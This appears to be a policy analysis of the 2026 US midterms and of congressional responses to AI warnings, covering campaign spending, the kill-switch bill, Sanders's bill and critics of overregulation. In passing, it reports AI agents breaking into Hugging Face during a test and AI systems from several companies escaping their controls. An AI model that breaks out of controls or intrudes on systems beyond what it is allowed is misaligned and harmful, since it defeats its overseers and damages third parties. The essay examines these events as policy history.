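Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. Chow (2026) says in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped them. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) give examples from Texas and Ohio, where candidates for governor and senator defeated Republicans after campaigning on voters' unease about data centres.

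Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which campaign advertising raised what the group calls tech accountability. It found two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and wants Democrats to believe that this message wins, but its description of the advertisements is still useful. The advertisements most often linked technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Some candidates warned that AI was dangerous, but the group lists this among the newer and less common messages.

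AI of any kind was probably not the main reason for the voters' backlash. Wiblin, who would have liked it to be decisive, guesses that it was the fourth or fifth most important. HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter, notes that voters did not rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. Democrats also won in places where they had not won for generations, which suggests that voters were angry with the governing party about many things.

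Two groups with opposite views on AI regulation spent heavily on the midterm elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, which wants stricter rules and received money from Anthropic and Amodei, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future, which wants light rules and received money from the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Leading the Future had the higher win rate, but many of its candidates were in safe seats.

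Public First and Leading the Future opposed each other most directly in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Bores lost by roughly four percentage points. His opponent had the support of the governor and a former mayor, so this race was not a clear test of AI as an issue either. Wiener did better and will bring his experience with California's laws to the House.

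### Congress in early December

The new majority makes legislation more likely, but the president can still veto it. Wiblin gives the Democrats 56 of 100 seats in the Senate and at least 250 of 435 in the House. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would need 4 Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that usually allow a final vote. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives, so it would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 40 in the House. Wiblin thinks reaching 60 votes in the Senate is probably achievable, but overriding a veto would be very hard unless supporters weakened the bill until it did little.

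He expects more from measures that both parties already like, such as stopping China from stealing models, and from hearings at which company staff must answer under oath. Hearings look very likely. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists many investigations of technology companies that members say they plan. Dangerous AI is one subject, but others include government surveillance, Google's dealings with schools and Nvidia's chips, so investigators could spend two years on technology without examining superintelligence.

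On 4 December, the Associated Press reported no clear agreement on which proposals a law should include or whether federal rules should override state rules. A new group, Irreplaceable, had just started a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the unsuccessful campaign for a nuclear freeze. Its director said a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws.

### Which responses can be traced to a warning?

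The speeches are the easiest to trace to Coxon's thread, because Cruz and Lieu referred to it directly and lawmakers had not begun calling for special sessions the week before. Gallego's proposal came in the same few days, so the thread probably prompted that too, although Lieu had privately suggested a select committee to his own party's leaders.

Two of the main bills, however, came before the post. Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the kill-switch bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* says they cited the attack as a reason for the bill. The FRONTIER Act came out the same day but grew from a draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had published on 4 June, so neither the post nor the attack can have prompted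 it.

These lawmakers had been working on AI for years. Obernolte and Lieu had led a 24-member House task force on AI in the previous Congress. ControlAI and three other campaign groups backed the kill-switch bill. So when the outrage came in September, specialists already had proposals ready, as Kingdon's theory would suggest, and most of the proposals were milder than the warning.

It is harder to tell whether the post influenced Sanders's bill. MeriTalk says the bill was introduced on 3 September, five days before the post, but that date is probably a mistake, because Sanders was still promising on 9 September to introduce it soon, and he and Casar unveiled it on 23 September. The bill would create a whole government department and came only two weeks after the post, so his staff may well have begun drafting it before Coxon resigned. Sanders's office justified it mainly by pointing to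 AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that had escaped their controls. Coxon may have affected the bill's timing and how many people noticed it more than whether it was written at all.

The companies' promises have the same mixture of causes. Amodei's essay followed Coxon's post so closely that the post may have hastened it, but the July and August letters show that the idea was already circulating. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own safety evaluations in the summer because their models had broken into real computer systems, but no leading company had stopped anything comparable in response to a letter.

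Wiblin credits the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation together with doing more than anything else to build support in Congress, and it may be impossible to separate their effects. People who heard a warning of extinction in 2023 had to imagine an AI system acting against its makers' wishes, but by September 2026 they had read about one. Hindustan Times compares Coxon to someone putting a match to a pile of worrying developments. The comparison seems fair, because earlier resignations over safety at the same companies had caused a much smaller reaction. A better test would be to count the lawmakers who supported new rules before the attack, between the attack and the post, and after the post.

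Binding laws are the response least attributable to Coxon. California passed its law a year before he resigned, and the frontier safety laws in New York and Illinois were in place by the middle of September 2026, too soon for his post to have produced them. The election results can't be attributed to him either, because campaigns were advertising about electricity bills and corruption, and the dispute over data centres had been growing all year.

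Naming a remedy did not reliably produce it. The March 2023 letter and the October 2025 statement each proposed a remedy that was not adopted, while the May 2023 statement proposed none and was followed by a summit. But the measures also differed in how much governments and companies would have to give up. Holding a summit requires little of a government, and accepting an outside auditor requires little of a company, whereas a company that pauses could lose its lead. The results so far fit the idea that governments and companies respond to warnings with measures that are easy to adopt, whether or not the warnings proposed them. These results can't show what would happen if a warning as widely read as Coxon's proposed a remedy that was both easy to adopt and useful.

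### The case that alarm produces bad rules

Some critics worry more that warnings will achieve too much than that they will achieve nothing. The Week's *Will AI end humanity?* quotes a *Washington Post* editorial which argued that people who work on AI have no special knowledge of what future machines will become. The editorial said the warnings could push Congress into overregulating and holding back a promising technology. Jeff Bezos owns the newspaper and co-founded an AI laboratory, but the point about knowledge is reasonable.

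The kill-switch bill gives the critics some support, because it might not apply to the Hugging Face attack that its sponsors used to justify it. The bill covers incidents outside structured testing, and systems that a company offers to others. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

The definition of superintelligence in Sanders's bill may instead be too broad. According to MeriTalk's summary, it includes systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Reporter.gr says that OpenAI told journalists in September that its latest model already amounted to artificial general intelligence. A prosecutor could quote that statement to argue that OpenAI's product was illegal, and the bill's penalties include prison. In other summaries, a system must exceed people in most domains, and a court would need to know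 which definition was meant.

Rules can also move the activity they are meant to stop. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, accepts that towns may refuse data centres but objects to a national ban. It mentions that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. Supporters of a treaty on superintelligence also think that a ban in one country would achieve little, but they use this argument to support a treaty.

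Thomas Claburn of the technology site The Register found the extinction warnings unpersuasive but still wanted laws that would send executives to prison when their models do harm. Such laws would not depend on predictions about future machines, and they suit harms such as fraud or a hacked hospital well. They could not be enforced after an extinction, because there would be no courts, so they appeal mainly to people who already doubt the warning.

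The fear of excessive regulation has not come true so far. After three years of warnings, the United States has no federal law that restricts the development of powerful AI, and the state laws mostly require companies to disclose information. The kill-switch bill also doesn't fit well with the charge that the warnings serve the biggest companies, because its thresholds put the whole burden on large developers.

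Wiblin thinks bad rules are a real danger, but a future one. He expects strong legislation to pass only after another demonstration of what AI can do, at least as shocking as the last. If it is severe enough, furious voters may want politicians to hurt AI companies whether or not that makes anyone safer, and many of the legislators who join in will know little about AI. He concludes that people should draft careful laws before the next incident. Drafting early would also leave time to check that a bill covers the incident that prompted it.
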